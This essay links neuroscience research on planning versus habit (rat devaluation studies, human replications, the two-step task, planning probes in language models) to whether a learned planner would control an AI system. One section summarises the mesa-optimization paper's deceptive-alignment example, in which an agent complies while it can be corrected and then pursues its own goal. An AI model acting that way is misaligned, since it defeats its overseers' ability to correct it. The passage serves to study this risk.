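# Planning and habit in the brain, and whether a planner inside an AI system would control it

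## The question and the ideas it rests on

Animals and people choose their actions in at least two ways. They can work out what each possible action would lead to and take the best one, or they can do what has worked before in the same situation. The two methods sometimes lead to different choices. Drummond and Niv give an everyday example in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a short introduction to the neuroscience. After moving house, a person can plan a new route home from work, but while talking to a friend or listening to the radio, the same person may turn towards the old address despite knowing where the new house is.

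The same problem can arise in a machine. After long training, a warehouse robot's software might contain one part that works out consequences and thousands of small reactions. If a pallet spills across the aisle, the planning part might rank going round by the next aisle highest, while a reaction that training strengthened on a million clear aisles pushes the robot straight ahead. The robot cannot do both, so something in its software must determine which it does. Neuroscience has theories of how the brain resolves such conflicts, but whether they apply to trained machines is a separate question. Several arguments about the dangers of AI depend on the outcome of such conflicts.

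A *planning component* is a part of a system that represents possible future actions, evaluates them, and passes on a preferred one. Working out the new route home is an example of planning. A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps a situation to a response without evaluating alternatives, such as turning left at the old junction because one always turns left there. *Arbitration* is whatever determines which process controls an action, or how much weight each gets, when they disagree. Psychologists use the narrower word *habit* for an action that continues for a while after its outcome has lost its value, and they test for habits by making the outcome worthless after training.

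### States, actions, rewards

Neuroscientists and AI researchers share a vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as "at the junction by the station". An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number the learner receives after an action that measures how good the immediate result was. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state or action is the total reward the learner can expect from that point on.

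Reward and value can have opposite signs. Suppose the driver gets 20 points for arriving home and loses one point for every minute on the road. From the junction, the ring road takes 12 minutes and the road through town takes 15, so the ring road has a value of 20 − 12 = 8 and the town road 20 − 15 = 5. Every minute on either road brings a negative reward, but both roads have a positive value because value includes the later reward for arriving home.

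A policy describes which action follows which state, but not how the choice is made. One driver might work out the figures 8 and 5 by adding up minutes on a mental map, while another might have them stored from hundreds of trips. On an ordinary evening both take the ring road, and an observer could not tell them apart. If the radio reports that the ring road is closed, the driver with the map can redo the sum at once, but the other driver's stored 8 won't change until that driver has sat in the queue.

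### How training shapes a network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. An input such as a sentence or a camera image is converted to a list of numbers, which successive layers transform into an output. Training usually starts from random parameters. A *loss function* scores how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. *Gradient descent* then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope for each parameter, and η sets the step size. The computer repeats this many thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the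 steps are chosen to increase expected reward instead of reducing loss. Programmers don't specify how the network should arrive at its answers, so training may produce any internal method that scores well and that small steps can reach.

### The learned optimizer

One method that might survive is search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the parameters. If the network it produces also runs such a search, say over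 possible plans, the network is a *learned optimizer*, for which the paper coined the term *mesa-optimizer*.

The two optimizers can have different objectives. Programmers choose the objective that gradient descent works towards, but the optimizer inside the network has whatever objective led to good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The programmers reward it for reaching a door. An agent that searches for routes to doors would earn the same scores as one that searches for routes to red things. Programmers could tell which one training had produced only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

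Why would training build a search at all, when it could build a large stock of heuristics? Often it has no reason to. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess has too many positions for that, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of the difference. Suppose training has a total of P units of optimization to spend, and the world contains N situations that each need their own way of acting. Building a search that contributes x units whenever the system runs costs f(x) units of training. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics, and training has to spread it over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

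(P − f(x)) / N + x.

One more unit of search adds a full unit to every situation and takes away f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the extra training that unit requires. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. If the extra unit requires 50 units of training, it is worth adding when there are 1,000 situations but not when there are 10. The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. One that matters a good deal here is that the N situations share nothing, so a heuristic tuned for one is useless in the next. Real situations overlap, so a heuristic can help in more of them than the formula assumes.

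The definition has also drawn objections. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in *Selection vs Control* that it leaves out systems that steer the world towards an outcome without searching, such as thermostats, plants and perhaps guided missiles. A reader of that post pointed to the opposite case, a system that searches inside a mistaken model of the world and so optimizes nothing outside itself. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski described a continuum from brute-force search through clever search and direct calculation to lookup tables, and added that a system without search is just as worrying as one with it if it is equally effective. So "planning component" and "heuristic" name the ends of a range, and a real network may contain much that falls between them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post, compares the workings of present-day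 network designs to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, whose instant reaction comes from years of slower calculation.

### Why control of the whole matters

The danger in the red-door example is that an agent with the wrong objective will act on it competently in conditions that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues take the argument furthest with what they call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid for five rounds. Its programmers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. They can correct it only after each of the first two rounds. If it heads for B during those rounds, they modify it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. An agent that plans across all five rounds and knows how the correction works will therefore look well-behaved until correction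 stops.

At every step of that story, the plan decides the move. If the same agent also had a heuristic, "go to the top-left corner", that overrode the plan whenever the two disagreed, the agent could compute the route to B in all five rounds and never take it.

Hubinger and colleagues largely leave this possibility out of their definition of the problem. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network and warn readers against imagining a subsystem or a smaller agent inside it, so the network's internal objective determines what its behaviour aims at almost by definition. However, they expect behaviour to look like a coherent pursuit of the objective *to the degree that* the search systematically selects the output, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is enough to produce coherent aims. The open question is how far search selects the output in a network where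 it is one computation among many.

In 2019 all of this was about future systems, and the paper left out worked examples from existing ones. Researchers have since found planning inside trained networks. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports plans that affect behaviour in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

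### Governing and overriding

Two definitions make the question testable. A process *governs* an action when changing its preference would change the action. A process is *overridden* when it reaches a preference but the system acts on a different one. "Preference" here means only the option the process rates highest, and implies no feeling or awareness.

A plan can fail to govern an action without being overridden. A month before the move, the driver has the route to the old house in mind and intends to turn left, which is also the habitual response. The car turns left, so nothing overrides the plan. But if the driver is so distracted that the car would have gone left whatever the plan was, the plan does not govern the turn. This becomes visible after the move, when the driver plans to turn right but the car still goes left. The plan is then overridden. A match between plan and action is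 therefore weak evidence that the plan is in charge. Testing this requires changing the plan, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the action follows.

An *activation intervention* changes a neural network's internal signals while it runs, to see what they cause. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used one on language models that were completing rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the model has to end the second with a word like "night". Ma and Rui first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from internal signals, on the signal at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models of three families, the probe could often predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced that signal with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, Google's 27-billion-parameter model, the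 second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line.

So in two of the three models, a probe could read information about the rhyme at the line break, but that information did not govern the output there. The experiment is small, and its main figures come from five pairs of prompts. The paper also acknowledges that the signal may be a passive trace of the earlier word, in which case it was never a plan. This is a good reason not to take a successful probe as proof of planning. The 63% figure also shows that information can govern the output partially.

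Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Their simplest test is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must pick "an" because "accountant" is coming. They located signals for the coming noun in Qwen-3 models, then silenced or amplified them. When the right article was "an", silencing the signals hurt performance and amplifying them corrected many failures. When it was "a", neither made much difference, although about as many of the planning signals were active. "A" is far more common in English, and the models tend to choose it anyway. Turning a signal up or down is a cruder test than swapping one planned word for another, but the pattern suggests that the same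 kind of planning signal can affect the output in one sentence and have little effect in another.

### Three possible answers

In an AI system with a planner among many heuristics, one possibility is that the planner controls the system. Heuristics would handle routine details and supply the planner with estimates, but a change in how the planner ranks options would change what the system does, and the planner's objective would be a good guide to the system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The arguments about learned optimizers assume this case.

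Another possibility is that heuristics override the planner often enough to matter. The system would form plans but then react instead of following them, as a distracted driver does, so its behaviour would be hard to predict from its objective. Scott Alexander's essay *Willpower, Human and Machine*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that some AIs will be weak-willed in this way for a time.

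Studies of the brain may also be little help in predicting whether a planner would control an AI system. Training might give a network a way of settling conflicts that animals don't have, or it might not produce a planner separate enough to conflict with anything. Results from rats and people would then favour neither outcome, and only measurements on the networks themselves could answer the question. A planner might also control one system but not another, or control the same system only in some situations.

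## How experiments tell habits from goal-directed actions

Before the move, the driver's left turn looks the same whether a plan or a habit produces it. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food, or out of habit. For much of the twentieth century, the dominant theories of learning assumed that reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the rat would not know what pressing brings. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that animals do act on an expectation of the outcome. The dispute made little progress until researchers had a way to test it (Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). Adams and Dickinson introduced such a test, called outcome devaluation, around 1980.

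### Outcome devaluation, step by step

A hungry rat first learns that pressing a lever delivers food into a small tray, the food magazine. Without involving the lever, the experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat that food until it wants no more or by injecting it with lithium chloride after it has eaten the food. The injection causes nausea and leaves the rat with an aversion to the food. A control group goes through a similar procedure that leaves the food as attractive as before. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, which no longer delivers food, and counts how often the rats press it.

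A rat that presses less than the controls must have combined two facts it learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must act on knowledge of what the action leads to, and want that outcome when it chooses. If the rat presses as often as the controls, psychologists class the pressing as a habit.

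The test has to be run without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat pressing purely out of habit would get food that now disgusts it, and the bad experience would weaken the habit. Its pressing would soon drop, just as a goal-directed rat's would, even though it had never worked out the consequences. When no food arrives, the rat can use only what it already knows. Experimenters often run a second test with the food restored, to check that the aversion took hold. If the rats then press less than the controls, their persistence in the first test can't mean that they still liked the food.

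### How much training it takes

Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for food, rewarding every press, until they had earned either 100 or 500 rewards. Half the rats in each group then acquired an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than their controls if they had earned 100 rewards, but about as much as their controls if they had earned 500. When pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups. So the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, but their dislike didn't reduce their pressing until they received the food for it again.

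Adams then tested which part of the longer training mattered, and found that the number of presses alone didn't explain the effect. Other rats made about 500 presses but earned only 100 rewards, because after the first 50 presses only about one in nine was rewarded. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when Adams trained them over two days, but not when he spread the training over ten. Another group earned only a few rewards by pressing and got the rest free, with the lever withdrawn. These rats were also insensitive to devaluation, which suggests that exposure to the reward contributes to the effect separately from practice at pressing.

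The reward schedule also affects whether a habit forms. On a ratio schedule the reward depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule a press is rewarded only after some time has passed, so extra pressing in the meantime gains very little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) trained rats on one schedule or the other for two sessions of 30 rewards each. Only the rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation. The difference remained when the groups were matched for the chance that a press would be rewarded or for the time between rewards. In Nelson's own experiments, overtrained rats became sensitive to the value of the food again when the schedule or the size of the reward changed. Nelson suggests that habits develop as the relation between pressing and reward becomes predictable.

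Dickinson (1985) explained such results with a two-process theory. Knowledge of outcomes controls an action at first, and with practice the link between situation and response increasingly controls it. A different kind of test supports the theory. In a 1998 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers, then delivered sugar solution at random times, except that pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to avoid the one that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

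The two stages may not always occur in this order. A 2017 rat study, *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, describes learning that is insensitive to devaluation from the start, before long practice. In such a case, insensitivity alone does not show that a long-practiced habit has taken over.

### Actions that stay goal-directed

Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found no such loss of sensitivity. They trained rats to make two responses for the same reward, one moderately and one extensively, and to poke their noses into a hole for a different reward. After they paired one of the rewards with illness, the extensively trained response was as sensitive to the loss of value as the moderately trained one. In a later study they found greater sensitivity after more training. Dickinson and colleagues suggested in 1995 that when an animal has several actions and rewards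 available, it keeps noticing which action brings which reward, and so continues to choose by outcome.

Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that many studies find no habit even after extensive training, and that the conditions habits need are still poorly understood. Single-response training and interval schedules help, but they do not guarantee a habit. The role of single-response training matters outside the laboratory because most everyday situations offer more than one possible action.

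Actions close to the reward may be another exception. A rat that presses a lever must then go to the magazine to collect its food. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, cite an experiment in which visits to the magazine stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, because the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats, and few other reports existed in 2005. A 2021 study of mice, *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, adds some support. After long training, the mice kept pressing for a reward that had lost its value, but their licking and their checking of the magazine still followed its value, and the difference remained days later. An animal can thus start a sequence with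 a habit and end it with a goal-directed action in the same task. Daw and colleagues explain both exceptions by how uncertain each process is about an action's value.

### Separating the two in the brain

A single process that becomes less flexible with practice might still explain the behavioural results. The evidence for two processes comes largely from brain damage, especially a pattern called a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse. If surgery simply made rats slower or duller, both kinds of damage should change behaviour in the same way.

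Much of this work concerns the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, takes its main input from sensory and motor areas of the cortex. Its inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, takes input from the prefrontal cortex and other association areas. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged one part or the other before training rats on interval schedules for long enough to produce a habit. Rats with sham surgery or dorsomedial damage pressed the lever regardless of devaluation. But rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less once the food had lost its value, as if they had never formed the habit.

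In 2005, Yin and colleagues found the opposite. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, before or after training, made pressing insensitive both to the value of the food and to whether pressing still produced it. Balleine, Delgado and Hikosaka (2007), in *The Role of the Dorsal Striatum in Reward and Decision-Making*, report the same result when experimenters temporarily silenced the region with the drug muscimol.

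In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), Killcross and Coutureau found that damage to two neighboring areas of the prefrontal cortex had opposite effects on sensitivity to devaluation. Intact rats were sensitive after limited training and insensitive after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area were insensitive even after limited training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic area, just below it, were sensitive even after extended training.

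A follow-up by Coutureau and Killcross is the most informative experiment of the series about which system controls behavior. They let the habit form with the infralimbic cortex intact and silenced the area only afterwards. The overtrained rats again adjusted their lever pressing to the value of the food. The test delivered no food, so they can't have learned the connection between lever and food from it. They must have had the knowledge all along, and as Nelson concludes, something had been actively suppressing it.

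The goal-directed process in an overtrained rat is therefore intact but does not control the rat's behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the habit *overrides* the process, in the sense defined earlier. The process may reach a preference against pressing each time without that preference affecting what the rat does, or the infralimbic cortex may keep it from reaching any preference at all. Silencing the area would restore goal-directed behaviour in either case, so the only way to tell them apart is to measure what the suppressed process computes during the habitual presses.

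Dolan and Dayan note that no direct connection is known from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, so any influence probably runs through other areas. They also note that researchers disagree about which part of the primate brain corresponds to the infralimbic cortex. Damage to the prelimbic cortex abolishes goal-directed control only if it occurs before training. This area seems to help a rat learn what its actions lead to, and the rat can later use that knowledge without it.

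### Overtraining people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues adapted the rat experiment for human volunteers. Abstract images showed people which key would earn them M&Ms and which would earn Fritos, and the snacks came on an interval schedule. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, and pressed the keys again without receiving any snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it. Brain scans showed activity rising over training in the back of the putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

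For nearly a decade, this was the only experiment to show that extra practice gives people habits of this kind. In 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues) reported five more attempts to show this, run between 2011 and 2016. Two of them closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
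| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48, or 96 over two days |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 (all did both) | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses in one day | about 8,600 over three days |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses in one day | about 11,400 over three days |

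To devalue the shock or the noise, the experimenters disconnected an electrode or took away an earpiece. To devalue coins, they announced a stock market crash. In all five experiments, people responded less when the outcome had been devalued. In the shock task, for example, responses to the disconnected side fell by 74% and responses to the live side by 2%. Longer training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any experiment. The noise task came closest to showing such an effect, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much. In the three tasks with rewards, the data were roughly four times as likely if training length made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did.

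De Wit and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from a null result. A few days of training may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. Tricomi's volunteers also lay in a noisy and possibly stressful scanner, while the replications took place outside one. The timing of an instruction could also explain the original finding. Tricomi told volunteers only on the first day that they didn't have to press for food they didn't want. The one-day group had just heard this when the test began, while the three-day group had heard it two days before.

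Later work has mostly gone against the original result. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two further replications, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues inside a scanner. Neither found an effect of training, so the scanner is unlikely to explain the difference from the original result. Both teams noticed that most people in both groups hardly adjusted after eating their fill, and concluded that the task creates habits so readily that a single day of training is enough.

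Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that those people still wanted the snack. Players didn't have to eat their winnings right away, and a person who was full might be happy to have M&Ms for later. So they replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth money, and after training announced that one of the two would now reduce a player's earnings. Among 107 students, 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day clearly changed their pressing, as did 40 of the 52 who had trained for three, so longer practice went with more flexibility. People who still rated the devalued treasure as pleasant changed their pressing less, and the same relation held in the data of Pool and Gera. The correlations are modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so incomplete devaluation probably accounts for only part of the earlier pattern. The study also lacked a comparison group with food. Still, if the task created full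 habits in one day, it is hard to see why people would be more flexible after three.

Long training also failed to produce a detectable habit in a different kind of test. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which people trained for up to three days on a key that made a reward more likely, after which pressing it made the reward less likely. People with long training cut back as much as those with little. Overtraining does affect responses when people have to answer very fast, but in unhurried tests, nobody has reliably turned a healthy adult's goal-directed action into a habit by repetition alone.

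### A strong habit or a weak goal

The studies so far identify habits by outcome devaluation, which tests whether an action persists after its outcome loses value. Experimenters can only infer from this persistence that the situation triggers the action.

Rats can get the same score on the test for different reasons. A rat with prelimbic damage presses a lever for food it doesn't want after limited training, and an intact rat does the same after extended training. But the damaged rat has had no more practice than intact rats that adjust without trouble, so nothing suggests that its habit is unusually strong. It lacks either knowledge of outcomes or the ability to act on that knowledge, so whatever link it has between the lever and pressing controls its behaviour by default.

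Research on psychiatric patients has the same ambiguity. In one avoidance experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did as well as healthy volunteers after three trials with each signal. After thirty more, they kept trying to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them, and did so more than the healthy group. The patients may form habits faster, but de Wit and colleagues think it at least as plausible that both groups formed the same habits and the healthy volunteers could hold them in check. Two findings support the second explanation. On a related task, the patients' failures were linked to how poorly they knew which response led to which outcome, but not to how well they knew which signal called for which response. Brain scans during avoidance found unusual activity in the caudate, which other work links to goal-directed control, and no difference in the putamen. However,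 studies of Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence have found some involvement of the brain's habit network, so the explanation may differ between conditions.

An animal or a person may also persist for reasons other than a strong habit or a weak goal. Eder and Dignath mention that a rat may press an empty lever to find out whether it still works, and that illness often leaves a food with some value. A smoker who has just had a cigarette knows that the craving will return, so it is reasonable to keep earning cigarettes for later. This behavior looks like habit, but it serves a goal that the experimenter failed to remove.

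Better evidence comes from changing the situation as well as the outcome. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength made no such difference. The popcorn was equally bad in both places, so neither a general indifference to stale food nor a general weakness in acting on goals can explain the difference. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports of how strong their habit was, and the habit had already formed over years of cinema visits.

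## Two ways to compute a choice: model-based and model-free

Devaluation experiments show whether an action depends on what its outcome is worth now, but not what the animal computes when it chooses. Reinforcement learning has two procedures, one that would produce each result. In *model-based control*, the learner computes the consequences of each action from a model of what leads to what. In *model-free control*, it chooses by stored values or tendencies learned from past reward, without computing consequences. In 2005 Daw and colleagues worked out both for a rat at a lever, in an example small enough to follow by hand.

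### Search and stored values

The rat's task has four states. At the start, S0, the rat can press the lever or look in the magazine. Pressing leads to S1, where a pellet lies in the magazine. Looking in the magazine at S1 leads to S3, where the rat has the food. Any other action leads to S2, where the trial ends without food. The rewards are R(S3) = 1 and R(S2) = 0.

The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is

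Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′).

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over every state the action could lead to, and "max" is the value of the best action available there. If s′ ends the trial, its worth R(s′) replaces the maximum. Since Q appears on both sides, the learner has to follow each branch to its end and carry the results back, a procedure called *tree search*. For the rat at S1, looking in the magazine has a value of 1 and pressing again has a value of 0, so the maximum is 1. Pressing at S0 always leads to S1, so it also has a value of 1.

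A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, a study of human choices, uses a standard version of the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ, where δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The reward just received is r, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the next action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. δ is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when the outcome is better than the stored value predicted. It matters to neuroscientists because neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire in a similar pattern. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, describe the discovery of this similarity as a turning point in the understanding of dopamine.

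Suppose α is 0.5 and both stored values start at 0. On the first trial, pressing brings no reward and the next action has a stored value of 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0. The food then raises the value of looking in the magazine to 0.5. On the second trial the value of pressing rises to 0.25 and that of looking in the magazine to 0.75, and on the third they reach 0.5 and 0.875. Value spreads backwards from the food one step at a time. A learner that searches can use the same experience at once, because anything it learns about one step enters the calculation for every earlier step.

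After long training, both procedures give pressing a value of 1. Then the experimenter makes the food worthless, so R(S3) falls to 0. The search now finds 0 at the end of every branch and returns 0 for pressing. The stored value is still 1, because it includes no record of which food produced it. Tasting the food away from the lever doesn't change it. In a test without food, the stored value falls as presses go unrewarded, but it falls just as fast in rats that still like the food, so the two groups don't differ.

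Search needs more computation to provide this flexibility. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, a full search evaluates 59,049 sequences, whereas using stored values takes one lookup per action. Daw and colleagues stress that both procedures have the same goal, and that each is an approximation with its own weaknesses.

### A task that tests for both on every trial

Outcome devaluation gives one measurement per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test many times. Seventeen healthy adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters, A and B. Suppose A led to a pink screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on the other 30%, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, each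 of which paid out money with its own probability. These probabilities drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning, while the 70/30 split never changed. The players knew that each first choice led mainly to one screen, but had to find out which.

Take round numbers a little outside that range. If the best character on the pink screen pays out with probability 0.8 and the best on the blue screen with probability 0.2, a model-based player computes:

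A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
B: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

Now the player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rarer route, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the winning blue character rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The model-based player recomputes A as 0.74 and B as 0.66. B gains more because it leads to blue more often, so A's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08. A model-free player who started with the same values, 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, credits the win directly to A. A rises to 0.81, B stays at 0.38, and A's lead grows to 0.43.

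People don't always take the option with the higher value, so the analysis turns a lead D into a probability of choosing A, 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β measures how consistently the person follows the values. With β at 5, close to the median in the experiment, the probability of choosing A is 77% before the win and, after it, 60% for the model-based player and 90% for the model-free one. In general, a model-free player tends to repeat a first choice after any win, while a model-based player tends to repeat it after a win by the common route or a loss by the rare route.

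The players used both methods. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but how much more depended on the route. The effect of winning was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, the effect of the route in 10, and both effects in 7.

To put a number on the balance, Daw and colleagues assumed that each person combined the two values:

Q(a) = w × Q_model-based(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a).

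Given values for w, β, the learning rates and a few other settings, this formula assigns a probability to each choice a person made. A computer searches for the values that make the person's whole series of choices most probable. The median w was 0.39, and half of the people fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Another setting, λ, determines how much of the final win or loss is credited directly to the first choice. In the example above, λ is 1, so the first choice gets full credit. If λ were 0, a win on the blue screen would raise the value of A only the next time A led there.

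The weight w is an average, since the analysis holds it constant over the session. A person who planned on two trials in five and reacted on the others could have about the same w as one who blended the two values on every trial. In a blend, both processes partly control every choice, whereas in the alternating case only one controls each choice. The two-step task was not designed to distinguish these two kinds of control.

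### Both kinds of value in the same brain areas

If the brain has a separate model-free system with its own prediction errors, those errors should reflect stored values alone, even in a person who plans. Researchers expected to find them in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine. Daw and colleagues found that activity there followed model-free prediction errors, but that adding model-based predictions explained it better. The model-based component was larger in people whose choices relied more on model-based values (a higher w). Daw and colleagues took these results as evidence against a separate model-free learner and for a more integrated system.

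A scanner measures blood flow, which reflects several kinds of neural activity, so the result is weak evidence about dopamine itself. Other researchers have since argued that flaws in the analysis probably produced the apparent mixture, and they found no model-free prediction errors in the region after correcting those flaws.

Recordings from single neurons avoid the first problem. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, by Miranda, Butler and colleagues, reports recordings from 661 neurons in two rhesus monkeys that played a version of the task. In simulations of that version, a model-based player earned 1.30 units of reward per trial, a model-free player 1.24 and a random one 1.00, so planning earned only about 5% more than using stored values. The monkeys' choices still showed a mixture of the two strategies, with model-based control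 dominant.

The clearest model-based signals came from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Its neurons tracked the reward, whether the transition had been common or rare, and the combination of the two, which a planner needs. About 30% tracked only model-based values, and another 18% tracked both kinds. The model-based signal appeared 280 milliseconds before the monkey saw the options, and the model-free signal 170 milliseconds after. In the caudate, the relative coding of the chosen and unchosen options flipped after a rare transition, which requires some knowledge of the task's structure.

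The two kinds of signal were less neatly divided between brain regions than the rat lesions would suggest. The putamen is the counterpart of the region that rats need to form habits, yet about a quarter of the putamen neurons tracked only model-based values. Model-free signals were weaker and less specific to the striatum than Miranda and colleagues had expected, and they suggest that long training on the task may be the reason. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that the recordings don't establish which of these signals drives the monkeys' choices.

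Miranda and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which applies to the behaviour as well as the neurons. A model-free learner can look like a planner if it has a good description of its situation. Suppose a monkey recognises two conditions, "pink is being rewarded" and "blue is being rewarded". It can then store a high value for A in the first and for B in the second. If a rare transition takes it to blue and it gets a reward, it concludes that blue is being rewarded and switches to B, without computing where B leads.

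### Planners with the wrong model

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free behaviour. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparently model-free behaviour in the two-step task comes from people who plan but have misunderstood the task.

They came to this by accident. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that they had wanted to study habits but found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect on people's choices, which neither kind of learning could explain. They suspected that their volunteers were confused, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave reasons for the rare transitions. Most of the evidence for model-free learning then disappeared.

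On an earlier poster of the same name, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported a median w of 0.76 for 21 people who heard a story about magic carpets and 0.79 for 24 people who heard one about spaceships. The figure was 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. The payout probabilities and the 70/30 split were the same as in the original, so planning was no more profitable than before.

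Simulations on the poster show how the confusion arises. One artificial player was purely model-based but learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. This player becomes much more likely to repeat a choice after a common win and only slightly less likely after a rare one. Averaged over common and rare transitions, winning makes repetition more likely, and the standard analysis attributes that pattern to stored values. The fitted w therefore indicates a mixture of model-based and model-free control, although the player has no model-free process.

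In the spaceship game, some of the opening pictures looked different but had the same meaning. A stored value for one picture should not carry over to another, but the leftover effect of reward was about as large when the picture changed as when it stayed the same. This is a further hint that the effect came from a faulty model of the game rather than a model-free process.

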